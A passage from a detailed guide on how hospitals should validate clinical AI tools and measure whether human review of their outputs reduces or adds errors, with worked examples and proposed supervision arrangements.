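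By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study. Publishing a bad result does not get a tool switched off, so each hospital needs someone whose job is to look for new studies of the tools it already has.

### From stored data to a trial

Even the outcome in the 2026 study depended partly on doctors' opinions. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so the researchers could not count cases that nobody treated. If an alarm prompts a doctor to order both, the patient also becomes more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alarm looks correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although sepsis rates did not change after the new version went live.

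Silent running avoids this problem because staff can't react to alarms they don't see. The hospital runs the tool on real patients as they arrive but hides its output from the people treating them, then compares the output with what happened. This also shows whether the tool works with live data, in which laboratory results arrive late and nurses enter patients' weights afterwards. The four health systems ran the old version silently once the new one had taken over. Ideally they would have tested both versions silently, but their wards already depended on the alerts. A hospital should therefore do its silent running before a tool first goes live. It also has to decide in advance what to do if the hidden output points to a patient in danger whom the staff have missed.

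A sensible order of testing starts with the cheapest and safest methods, so that a poor tool fails before it can affect anyone.

1. **Stored data.** Testers run the tool on past cases that its developers did not use to build it.
2. **Outside hospitals.** Researchers elsewhere repeat the test on their own patients.
3. **Local records.** The buying hospital tries the tool on its own past patients, chooses a threshold and checks whether accuracy is worse for any group.
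4. **Silent running.** The tool processes live cases for long enough to include a fair number of patients with the condition.
5. **A trial.** The hospital assigns patients or wards at random to care with or without the tool and compares how the patients fare.

AI agents, which search records and use other software to reach an answer, need an extra check in the early stages. *VITAL*, a proposal for testing agents in drug development (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), reports experts' view that nobody can assess such systems from their final outputs alone. For example, an agent may reach the right diagnosis from the wrong patient's scan, so testers should read a sample of its intermediate steps.

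If doctors already know that a drug combination is dangerous, an alert that reliably prevents it is probably worth having even without a trial. A sepsis alarm needs a trial because its value depends on whether staff respond in time and whether false alarms take them away from other patients. The 2026 study was not designed to measure the effect on deaths, and a council report in the AMA's *Reference Committee E* (2026) concluded that the effect of AI decision support on patient outcomes remains undetermined.

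One reason is that trials have to be large. If 10% of patients with sepsis die and a good alarm would reduce this to 8%, then by the standard calculation a trial would need about 3,200 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Michigan's hospital counted 1,345 sepsis patients in four months, so it would need more than a year and a half to enroll enough. A trial that assigned whole wards instead of individual patients would need even more people, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar results.

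### Who should do the testing

Developers get better results from their own tools than outsiders do, so the testers should not gain from a good result. That excludes the supplier's staff and paid advisers, and perhaps the manager who argued for buying the tool. The testers should choose cases the developer has never seen, and set the outcome and the threshold before seeing any results. They also need a contract that lets them publish unfavourable results.

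When evaluators can't be completely independent of a tool's developers, good study design can partly compensate. People from the MYCIN project ran the 1979 study, but they had an outsider choose the cases and specialists at other institutions judge the answers without knowing whose they were. A hospital testing software that its own staff wrote could do the same.

Testers with no financial interest can still share the developers' blind spots, as may have happened with the Watson assessor who had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering, so at least one assessor should come from a different tradition of practice. The team also needs a statistician to work out how many cases are enough, and someone who uses the tool on the ward to say which errors would matter there.

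Existing AMA policy applies a similar rule to explanations. Only independent third parties, such as regulators or specialty societies, should decide whether an algorithm counts as explainable, and an explanation is no substitute for evidence of safety and effectiveness, such as a randomised trial. This advice is sound because physicians in Yan's experiment readily preferred a model's visible reasoning even though most of its answers were wrong.

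### Whether small hospitals can afford it

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The guidance advises hospitals to ask a supplier how it tested the tool and looked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. It also says hospitals should confirm that someone has tested or tuned the tool on local data, and keep checking it after launch, more often if it influences clinical decisions. The guidance is voluntary and does not assess particular products.

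The certificate that the Joint Commission launched in 2026 recognises hospitals with good governance and monitoring but does not certify individual tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A patient or a new doctor could easily mistake it for proof that the hospital's sepsis alarm is accurate.

Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, object that many hospitals can't follow the guidance. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and a small hospital is likely to buy a finished product and rely on the supplier's claims about it. Among hospitals that use AI, 61% had tested its accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested it for bias. Cohen told the Harvard Gazette that, according to people at large hospital systems, properly vetting a complex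 new algorithm and its implementation can cost $300,000 to $500,000 (Harvard Gazette, *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*). That figure is second-hand and covers a full assessment, so a basic local check should cost much less. But he is right that having thousands of hospitals repeat the same work would be wasteful.

Palmieri and colleagues compare vetting AI tools with the way hospitals check doctors. A state agency licenses physicians, so a hospital doesn't examine each new one from scratch, but no such agency exists for AI. CHAI proposed a network of private "assurance laboratories" to vet algorithms for everyone. The Biden administration favoured the idea and the Trump administration opposes it. The worry is that CHAI, a coalition that includes many companies, would protect the dominant suppliers and act as an unofficial regulator.

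The Epic results suggest how to divide validation between outside researchers and individual hospitals. The second version beat the first at all four sites, and a small hospital can reasonably accept that finding without repeating the study. But the score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the sites, so no central laboratory could have chosen one threshold for all of them. A hospital that skips the local tuning can't rely on the published accuracy, because the researchers tested only tuned models.

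Small hospitals are short of patients as well as money. A hospital needs roughly 90 patients with sepsis to estimate, within about 10 percentage points, the share of sepsis cases that an alarm catches. At the average sepsis rate in the four health systems, it would need data on about 2,800 patients to find that many. Several small hospitals with similar patients and the same record system could pool their cases and share a statistician, as long as each hospital tests its own laboratory links. A hospital that can't do this should put off buying the tool or choose a simpler one it can check.

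The AMA's June 2026 policy won't fill this gap soon. The AMA announced that it would press for audits of AI tools at least once a year and whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. However, Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (2026), published by the AMA, lists these audits under the tools that health plans use to review and deny care. For clinical decision support, the association promised to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for evidence, evaluation and validation. Its delegates also want autonomous tools to have auditable data on safety and effectiveness. The AMA will argue for these positions, but they don't oblige any hospital or supplier to act. A hospital could still adopt the audit schedule now by writing it into its contract with the supplier, including a duty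 to give notice before the model changes.

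## Measuring what a human reviewer adds

Validation measures how often a tool is wrong. If a clinician checks each output before anyone acts on it, the hospital also needs to know whether she corrects more errors than she introduces.

### The error rate after review

The calculation uses three rates. The tool's error rate, *e*, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of the tool's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

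After review, the remaining errors are the ones the reviewer missed, e(1 − d), plus the ones the reviewer introduced, (1 − e)f:

error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The table shows what would happen to 1,000 outputs from each of two tools if a reviewer caught 60% of errors and wrongly changed 2% of correct outputs.

| | Tool wrong 5% of the time | Tool wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
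| Errors before review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 30 | 6 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 20 | 4 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 19 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | 39 (3.9%) | about 24 (2.4%) |

The same reviewer, working equally well with both tools, reduces the first tool's errors by a fifth but more than doubles the second tool's. The second tool is more accurate, so she has very few errors to catch but just as many correct outputs that she could wrongly change.

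Review breaks even when corrections equal spoiled outputs, that is, when ed = (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives

e = f ÷ (d + f) = 0.02 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 3.2%

This reviewer improves any tool that is wrong more than 3.2% of the time and worsens any tool that is wrong less often. She is 30 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one (60% ÷ 2%), so she fixes more errors than she introduces only when the tool produces fewer than 30 correct outputs for every error. The first tool produces 19 and the second produces 99, so she improves only the first.

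With an accurate tool, a hospital gains more by reducing false overrides than by catching more errors. If this reviewer caught every error but wrongly overrode 2% of correct outputs, the second tool's error rate would still rise from 1% to 2%.

### What the formula assumes

The break-even calculation treats every error as equally harmful, which is often untrue. Suppose the tool's errors are missed drug interactions, and a false override only delays a safe prescription by an hour. If clinicians judge a missed interaction ten times as harmful, the break-even point becomes f ÷ (10d + f), or about 0.3%, and reviewing the tool with a 1% error rate is well worth it. Clinicians should agree on the weight before they see any results, because a large enough weight can justify almost any review.

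The formula also assumes that each case has one right answer and that somebody can find out what it is. A reviewer who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another has noticed a problem, but the patient still has a wrong diagnosis, so this counts as a miss.

A third assumption is that d and f stay the same when e changes. A reviewer who sees one error a month may look less closely than one who sees one a day. Values of d and f measured with an old version of a tool may therefore be wrong for the new one.

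Finally, the formula leaves out the reviewer's time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI-drafted replies with real ones and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. Such review could reduce errors and still be a poor use of a physician's time.

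### Why a reviewer's misses cluster on the tool's errors

A clinician's score on ordinary cases is usually too high to use as d, because cases that are hard for the tool are often hard for people too.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out the mathematics for breast screening. In their example, computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious features on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. They treat the reader and the software as two parts of one system, each able to make up for the other's failures. If neither looks at the other's work, the chance that both miss the same cancer is

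(software's miss rate × reader's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two tend to fail on the same cases. It is zero if their failures are independent and negative if each tends to do well on the cases where the other tends to fail. A hypothetical set of 100 cancers shows how much this can matter.

| | 80 clear cancers | 20 faint cancers | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software misses | 5% | 30% | 10 |
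| Reader misses | 10% | 60% | 20 |
| Both miss | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4 |

Of 100 cancers, the software misses ten and the reader misses 20. If their failures were independent, they would miss two cancers in common (10% × 20%). They miss four in common, and the extra two are the covariance. The reader finds 80% of all the cancers but only 60% of those the software missed, or six of ten. This happens even though neither influences the other, because most of the cancers the software misses are faint.

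The detection rate also changes with the mix of patients. Strigini and colleagues give an example, with made-up but realistic figures, in which difficult cancers are 20% of the cases in a trial and 10% in ordinary screening. An equally skilled reader would catch 39% of the software's misses in the trial and 54% in practice. A hospital that used d from a published trial could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate the rate for its own readers.

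In the same example, cutting the software's misses on easy cancers by 90% lowers the final miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on those cancers without its help. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. A supplier's claim that a new version makes fewer errors therefore matters less if reviewers were already catching the errors it removed.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports research in which people and AI made systematically different errors, so a professional could often make up for the AI's mistakes. The research used written case descriptions rather than real patients. How much the errors overlap depends on the tool and the task, so a hospital has to measure it.

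### When the output itself misleads the reviewer

A reviewer who sees the tool's output may also be influenced by it. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, separated this influence from the difficulty of the cases. They chose 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. The software had marked only 10 of the cancers correctly, put its marks in the wrong place on 11 and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others saw them without. The table gives the share of decisions that were correct.

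| | With the software's marks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

The right-hand column shows that the cancers the software missed were also harder for people to find. Readers who never saw the software's marks found 90% of the cancers it had marked but only 46% of those it had left unmarked. Readers who saw the marks found only 21% of the unmarked cancers, and this drop is probably due to the software's influence. Six of the cancers may have been invisible on any mammogram, but with those excluded, the rates were still 54% without the marks and 33% with them.

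Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took an unmarked film as reassurance. The software put about two marks on an average case, most of them false alarms, so the absence of marks was more informative than their presence. Some readers may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly, and others may have noticed something odd and then dismissed it. This habit has some merit, since readers with the software did somewhat better on healthy unmarked films, but it fails when the software misses a sign of disease, which is when a reviewer is supposed to help.

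The size of the effect may not carry over to a real clinic. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the first one's results. Half of their cases were cancers, compared with fewer than 1% in screening, and an earlier trial had led the readers to expect software that missed far fewer cancers. But according to *The message matters*, several later experiments also found that people miss more cancers when the software fails than when they have no software.

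In the earlier trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the software, which had no significant effect on average. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed the data and found that the software helped the less discerning readers and hindered the more discerning ones. A hospital should therefore calculate d and f for each reviewer with enough cases, since the tool may hinder its best reviewers.

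### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers had documented automation bias in medicine long before language models. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed the evidence and found that decision support usually improved performance, but that studies often overlooked the new errors it could cause. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* gives the team's main figures. Clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time, and in a later analysis by the same team, wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. Neither figure measures how often reviewers miss a tool's errors. The first, for example, excludes doctors who would have been wrong anyway and accept the tool's wrong answer.

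More recent experiments give enough detail to calculate d and f. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the grades. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table applies the formula to those 40 and to the experiment in which Küper and colleagues gave 223 dermatologists advice on pictures of skin lesions.

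| Reviewers | Tool's error rate | d | f | Break-even point | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 30% | 20% | 20% | 51% | 38% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 30% | 25% | 19% | 43% | 36% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 30% | 46% | 18% | 28% | 29% |
| Dermatologists | 21% | 44% | 30% | 40% | 35% |

Only the very experienced radiologists improved on the tool, and only by a point. The inexperienced ones were as likely to change a correct grade as a wrong one, so their review made the grading worse.

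These figures probably make f look worse than it would be in practice. The participants had to give their own answer for every picture, whereas a doctor signing off an output can accept it unless something seems wrong. Scoring was also strict for both groups, so a radiologist who chose the neighbouring grade was marked wrong. The values of d are harder to discount, because they show how often experts reached the right answer after a tool had given them the wrong one.

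Training physicians to use AI doesn't solve the problem. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the researchers first taught physicians what language models can do and how to evaluate their answers. They then randomly assigned the physicians to receive ChatGPT advice on six written cases, either without errors or with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The physicians could ignore the advice. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the errors, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 23 percentage points.

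The newsletter attributes the drop to exposure to AI, but both groups had AI advice, which was right for one group and wrong for the other. Part of the gap is therefore the help that the group given wrong advice didn't get. To show that wrong advice did active harm, the trial would have needed a third group with no advice. Jabbour and colleagues had found such harm in an earlier randomised study, summarised by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*. Systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and pictures explaining the AI's answer did not remove the effect.

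### Doctors reviewing drafted messages

Physicians increasingly review text that a model drafted for them. Biro and colleagues tested how well they do this in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics worked through 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

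Each error got past 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, so the detection rate was 25% to 35%. With only four errors, the result reflects those particular mistakes as much as the physicians, and a different four might have given 50%. Still, the observed rate is far below what most patients would expect from a doctor who reads a message before sending it.

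A physician who catches only 30% of errors still reduces the number of errors if she never spoils a correct draft. If she spoils 2% of correct drafts, she adds as many errors as she removes when the tool's error rate is 6.3%, and adds more than she removes when it is lower. Anyone repeating this study should therefore score the edits to the 14 correct drafts as carefully as the edits to the four with errors.

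Other kinds of review work much better. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those are shares of notes, reviewers corrected at least 88% of the faulty ones. These reviewers had some advantages over the physicians in Biro's study. Errors were so common that nobody could assume a note was fine, and a clinician who was in the room remembers what the patient said. Omissions remain hard to find, as missing alerts are. Review also took time, an average of 4.5 minutes per draft in one simulation.

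A randomised trial of Google's AMIE system, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, gave a more encouraging result for language models. General cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, though some were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. The researchers say that the cardiologists usually identified the fabrications, and that cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% comes from the reviewers' own reports, so it leaves out anything they missed and can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The lower number of errors overall is better evidence that the combination worked.

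### Comparing the pair with the tool alone

Most studies of AI in medicine compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't. On that comparison, an analysis of 52 studies found that clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. But fewer than half of the human–AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which attributes the analysis to Liu and colleagues, also notes that teams did so less often than expected.

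The two findings are compatible. Suppose a clinician alone is right in 75% of cases, the tool alone in 85%, and the clinician with the tool in 82%. The clinician is seven points more accurate with the tool than without it, but three points less accurate than the tool alone. The first figure is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to give doctors the tool, and the second to one deciding whether to keep a doctor's review of its output.

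A team can fail to beat both its members because the clinician was the more accurate one and the tool made her less accurate. That team may still have been more accurate than the tool alone, in which case dropping the clinician would have reduced accuracy. The results therefore don't show that review did harm in more than half of those teams.

How much a reviewer adds seems to depend a great deal on whether the reviewer or the tool is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. An article on epocrates describes a one-sided pattern in a set of 106 experiments, in which collaboration improved results when the humans were better than the model to begin with. This makes sense in terms of the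 formula, because a person who is better than the tool will tend to have good reasons for changing its answers, while a person who is worse needs some way of knowing which of her disagreements to act on.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes the pessimistic reading. Its researchers reanalysed all 74 studies behind the average and argue that the experimenters paid too little attention to whether people could learn. The objection is fair for medicine. A pharmacist who has used a tool for a year might discover where it goes wrong, which a volunteer can't do in an hour. But she will learn only if somebody tells her how her overrides turned out, and many hospitals never give pharmacists that feedback.

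Trials with language models have often shown the same gap between physicians using a model and the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which those who had a model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group. The physicians with the model had access to better answers but made little use of them. The evidence since then is more mixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that adding a clinician did not consistently improve on the model's performance in studies that also tested the model alone. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2026 trial in which AI helped physicians whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but physicians working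 with AI again did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

### When the tool is more accurate than its reviewer

In June 2026, a German team described an AI agent called MIRA in *Nature*. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), the researchers recreated real patient cases in a simulated emergency department. MIRA questioned virtual patients, ordered tests, interpreted the results and prepared treatment decisions, choosing from more than 85,000 possible actions. Physicians worked through cases with the same tools. The Hindustan Times reports that across 311 cases, MIRA's diagnostic accuracy was 87.8% and the physicians' was 78.1%.

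*AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making*, from pharmaphorum, describes MIRA as about as accurate as two groups of physicians across eight conditions and more accurate on some, notably pancreatitis. The physicians had to question a simulated patient, so they lost whatever they would normally learn from seeing a real one. On the other hand, MIRA ran on a model that was already outdated when the study appeared, according to The Decoder, and a current one would probably do better.

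The university calls MIRA a co-pilot and says that responsibility will always remain with physicians. A physician who checked MIRA by working up each case herself and always using her own answer would raise the error rate from 12.2% to 21.9%. MIRA makes about seven correct diagnoses for every wrong one, so to lower the error rate, the physician must be more than seven times as likely to change a wrong diagnosis as a correct one. If she corrects 40% of the errors, she must change fewer than 5.6% of the correct diagnoses.

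Whether a physician reviewer can catch MIRA's errors depends on how far her own errors overlap with them, and the two accuracy figures don't measure that overlap. In 1,000 cases, MIRA would make 122 errors. If the physicians' errors were independent of MIRA's, they would have diagnosed 95 of those 122 cases correctly, and a good review could prevent most of the harm. If they failed wherever MIRA failed, they would have diagnosed none of them correctly, and review by similar physicians would not help.

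Even in the favourable case, disagreement alone is a poor reason for the physician to overrule the tool. Only she would be right in 95 cases and only MIRA in about 192, so MIRA would be right in about two-thirds of the cases where exactly one of them is. To overrule it, she would need another reason to think she was right, such as a fact the tool didn't have, or a third opinion.

A less accurate reviewer can still be valuable in two situations. She may be good at spotting rare, disastrous errors even if she is mediocre at close calls, in which case counting all errors equally undervalues her. Or she may know something that isn't in the record, such as that the patient has stopped taking his tablets. In both situations, a hospital would do better to ask her to look for specific things than to diagnose every case again.

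### Measuring d and f in one hospital

The test that takes the least work looks at the outputs that reviewers changed. Suppose the tool that is wrong 5% of the time produces 5,000 outputs, and the reviewer again catches 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs. She changes 245 outputs, correcting 150 errors and spoiling 95 correct ones. A panel of clinicians sees both versions of each of the 245, in random order and without being told which came from the tool, and decides which is right. The panel also needs any later findings, such as a biopsy result.

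The whole benefit of review compared with no review is 150 minus 95. The errors that the reviewer missed don't count, because they would have reached the patient anyway. A hospital can therefore find out whether review is helping without knowing d or the tool's error rate, but it needs enough cases. In 1,000 outputs the counts would be 30 and 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To estimate how many errors the reviewer missed, the hospital has to check the outputs that the reviewer accepted. A second clinician reads a random sample of these cases without seeing the tool's answer or the first reviewer's decision, and the panel settles any disagreement. In the example, 100 of the 4,755 accepted outputs are wrong, so a sample of 500 would contain about ten errors. That scales up to roughly 100 missed errors, so d is 150 ÷ (150 + 100), or 60%. An estimate based on ten errors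 is rough, and the second clinician will miss some of the same hard cases as the first reviewer, so the estimate of d will be too high.

Planted errors avoid that weakness because the testers know where the errors are. The protocol for the 2025 trial *Trust or Verify?* is a good model. It used deliberate errors, and the reviewers who scored the answers didn't know which group each physician was in. A hospital could run its own version as follows.

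1. **Collect real errors.** Take them from silent running, incident reports and the blind readings, and copy them into similar cases.
2. **Match the difficulty.** Most of the planted errors should be in the kinds of case that the tool really gets wrong.
3. **Protect patients.** Use a test system that is separate from live records, like the one described in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, or have the software withhold the altered output whatever the reviewer decides.
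4. **Tell staff that tests will happen, but not when.**
5. **Score what the patient would have received.** A reviewer who flags an error but leaves it in place hasn't corrected it.

The second step is easy to get wrong. In Strigini's example of ordinary screening, errors planted at random would fall mostly in easy cases. The reader would catch about 75% of the planted errors but only 54% of the software's real errors.

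It takes about 100 planted errors to estimate a detection rate of 60% to within 10 percentage points. If one output in five is wrong, as in Biro's study, reviewers need to see only 500 outputs, but they will soon become suspicious and check more carefully than usual. If one in 100 is wrong, they will behave normally but need to see 10,000. A hospital can spread the test over several months and pool the results of reviewers who do the same job.

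A hospital can also give the planted cases to a few clinicians with the tool's output hidden, as Alberdi and colleagues did. If these clinicians get the cases right and the reviewers don't, the output is misleading the reviewers, and showing it differently may help. If both groups get them wrong, the hospital needs a reviewer with other expertise or more information about the patient.

All these methods depend on a correct answer, which may be in dispute. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of counting plasma cells in bone marrow to diagnose a blood cancer. Experienced specialists classify borderline cells differently, and a majority vote hides their disagreement. Disputed answers matter most for f, because false overrides are rare. Each time the panel wrongly sides with the tool, it counts a good correction as a false override. Ten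 such mistakes among the 245 changed outputs would turn a score of 150 to 95 into 140 to 105. The panel should be able to answer "can't tell", and the hospital should report those cases separately.

The results go out of date. If an update cuts the tool's error rate from 5% to 1%, this reviewer's changes will make its outputs worse overall instead of better, even if she works exactly as before. Her skill may also fade as she relies on the tool. The panel should therefore look at a new batch of changed outputs after every major update.

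## Choosing how much supervision the tool needs

Once a hospital knows how often a tool is wrong and what a reviewer adds, it can decide how people should supervise the tool. A person in the loop approves each output before anyone acts on it. A person on the loop watches the tool at work and steps in when something looks wrong. A person over the loop sets the tool's rules and reviews its overall results.

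The table compares the three for an invented program that handles 400 repeat-prescription requests a day.

| | What the pharmacist does | Staff time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves every request | 20 hours a day, at 3 minutes each | She approves by habit, or patients wait for their medicine |
| On the loop | Checks the 20 requests a day that the software marks as unusual; the rest go through after an hour unless she stops them | 1 hour a day of checking, but somebody must be on duty whenever the software runs | The error wasn't among the 20, or she was busy for that hour |
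| Over the loop | Decides which medicines the software may renew, and reads 200 random renewals a month | About 33 hours a month, at 10 minutes each | Errors reach patients before anyone looks |

The pharmacist on the loop relies on the software to flag its own mistakes. If it renews a dangerous prescription without flagging it, she has no reason to open the request. Her silence also counts as approval, so renewals go through while she is out for a fire drill just as they would if she had carefully decided to allow them.

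When a person supervises over the loop by reviewing a sample of the tool's outputs, they find repeated faults, but only after many requests have been affected. Suppose an update makes 1% of renewals wrong. A random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one wrong renewal (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), but by the end of the month the fault has affected about 120 requests. A mistake that happens only once will almost never be in the sample.

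A hospital can supervise some of a tool's actions more closely than others. For example, the tool might renew a prescription for skin cream by itself but hold every request for warfarin until a pharmacist approves it.

### What should decide it

The first consideration is how long human approval takes, because the delay can rule it out altogether. Approval delays every patient, including those for whom the tool was right. If it takes 15 minutes and the tool is right 95 times in 100, then 95 patients wait so that a reviewer can look for five errors, some of which the reviewer will miss. That wait is well worth accepting for a routine referral but far too long for a stroke.

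The hospital should then ask whether the reviewer could reach the right answer herself with the information and time she has. A pharmacist can look up a drug interaction in seconds, but a doctor reviewing a forecast that a patient will deteriorate in the next 12 hours can only compare it with her own forecast. If her forecasts are usually worse than the software's, her approval adds little.

The amount of protection a tool needs depends on how severe the harm from an error could be, and how soon someone has to review an action depends on whether it can be undone. A wrong date for next year's eye test does no damage for months, so a monthly audit can catch it, while a wrong insulin dose can do harm the same night. Even a reversible mistake may go uncorrected, since a clinic can withdraw a mistaken rejection of a referral only if somebody finds out about it.

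A reviewer can make an accurate tool's results worse, as the break-even calculation showed. If a hospital's measured error rates show that this is happening, it should stop requiring review, even when the possible harm is severe, unless the reviewer is catching the worst errors. Severe harm calls for strong protection, but human approval is only one form of it. A hospital that hasn't yet measured error rates should start by requiring approval wherever time allows, and collect the data during that period.

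Sometimes no form of supervision is adequate, because a tool acts too fast for anyone to approve its actions, produces outputs that nobody can check, and can kill patients when it is wrong. The hospital can still limit what the tool may do, for example by setting a maximum dose or listing patients it must not treat, and require evidence from trials. If the hospital can do neither, it shouldn't use the tool.

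### A head-scan reader, an insulin adviser and a drafting assistant

| | Head-scan reader | Insulin-dose adviser | Drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Flags possible bleeding and moves the scan up the radiologist's list | Tells patients at home how much insulin to take | Drafts replies to patients' messages |
| Worst likely harm | Death or disability | Dangerously low blood sugar | From a missed appointment to a missed emergency |
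| Can anyone undo the action? | The list order, yes; a treatment, often not | Not after the injection | Yes, until the patient acts on the reply |
| Time to review | Minutes | Hours, but the doses keep coming | Hours or days |
| Can a reviewer check it? | Yes, from the scan | A clinician can, from the readings; a patient hardly can | Yes, if she opens the record |
| Sensible arrangement | No approval to reorder the list; a person in the loop for diagnosis and treatment | A person over the loop, and another on the loop for alarms | In the loop for clinical replies, over the loop for administrative ones |

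Asking the radiologist to approve each change to her list would be pointless, because she would have to read the scan to do it. But if the software marks six of 40 waiting scans and each takes five minutes to read, a patient whose bleed it missed may wait up to 30 minutes longer. The hospital should therefore cap the wait for unmarked scans. The radiologist still reads every scan and makes the diagnosis, and she can check the software's answer against the image. She is likely to be least reliable on unmarked scans, as the mammogram readers were.

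The FDA cleared UpDoc, an insulin adviser, in December 2025. The software is for adults with type 2 diabetes, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the blood-sugar targets, and the software calculates the patient's instructions from those settings. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that a language model handles the conversation with the patient, but a fixed algorithm calculates the doses.

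A clinician with 500 patients, each receiving one instruction a day, would need nearly 17 hours a day to approve every instruction at two minutes each, so patients' safety must depend mostly on the limits. Suppose a plan adds 2 units every three days for as long as morning readings are high. If a patient is on the right dose of 20 units but a faulty meter reads too high, the dose will rise to 24 units after a week and 40 after 30 days, double what the patient needs, unless it reaches the maximum first. The clinician can choose the maximum and the date of her next review together, so that the dose can't go far wrong before the review.

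Two details in the FDA's summary affect staffing. The clinician's safety instructions in UpDoc cover non-emergency episodes of low blood sugar, so the hospital has to decide who answers when it is an emergency. The FDA also agreed in advance to certain changes by the manufacturer, including to the highest dose a clinician can set and to what the software recognises as a symptom of low blood sugar. The company must notify users, but somebody at the hospital has to read the notice and decide whether its patients' plans still make sense. (The summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The FDA relied on the product's similarity to an older one, on software documentation and on usability tests, so the hospital will have to measure for itself how often patients get into trouble.)

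A doctor using the drafting assistant has the patient's record and time to check each draft, but the physicians in Biro's study missed most of the errors in theirs. One remedy is to focus the doctors' attention on clinical messages. Suppose 210 of 300 daily messages are about administrative matters such as appointments and opening hours, and a doctor spends 30 seconds approving each reply. If a clerk reads a weekly sample of those replies instead, the doctors save 105 minutes a day, which gives them over a minute more for each of the 90 clinical replies. The hospital could also stop the software from drafting replies to messages that mention chest pain or a new medicine, and have a doctor write them from scratch. This depends on sorting the messages correctly, so the clerk's weekly check should include a search for clinical questions that were sorted as administrative.

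### The legal minimum in the United States

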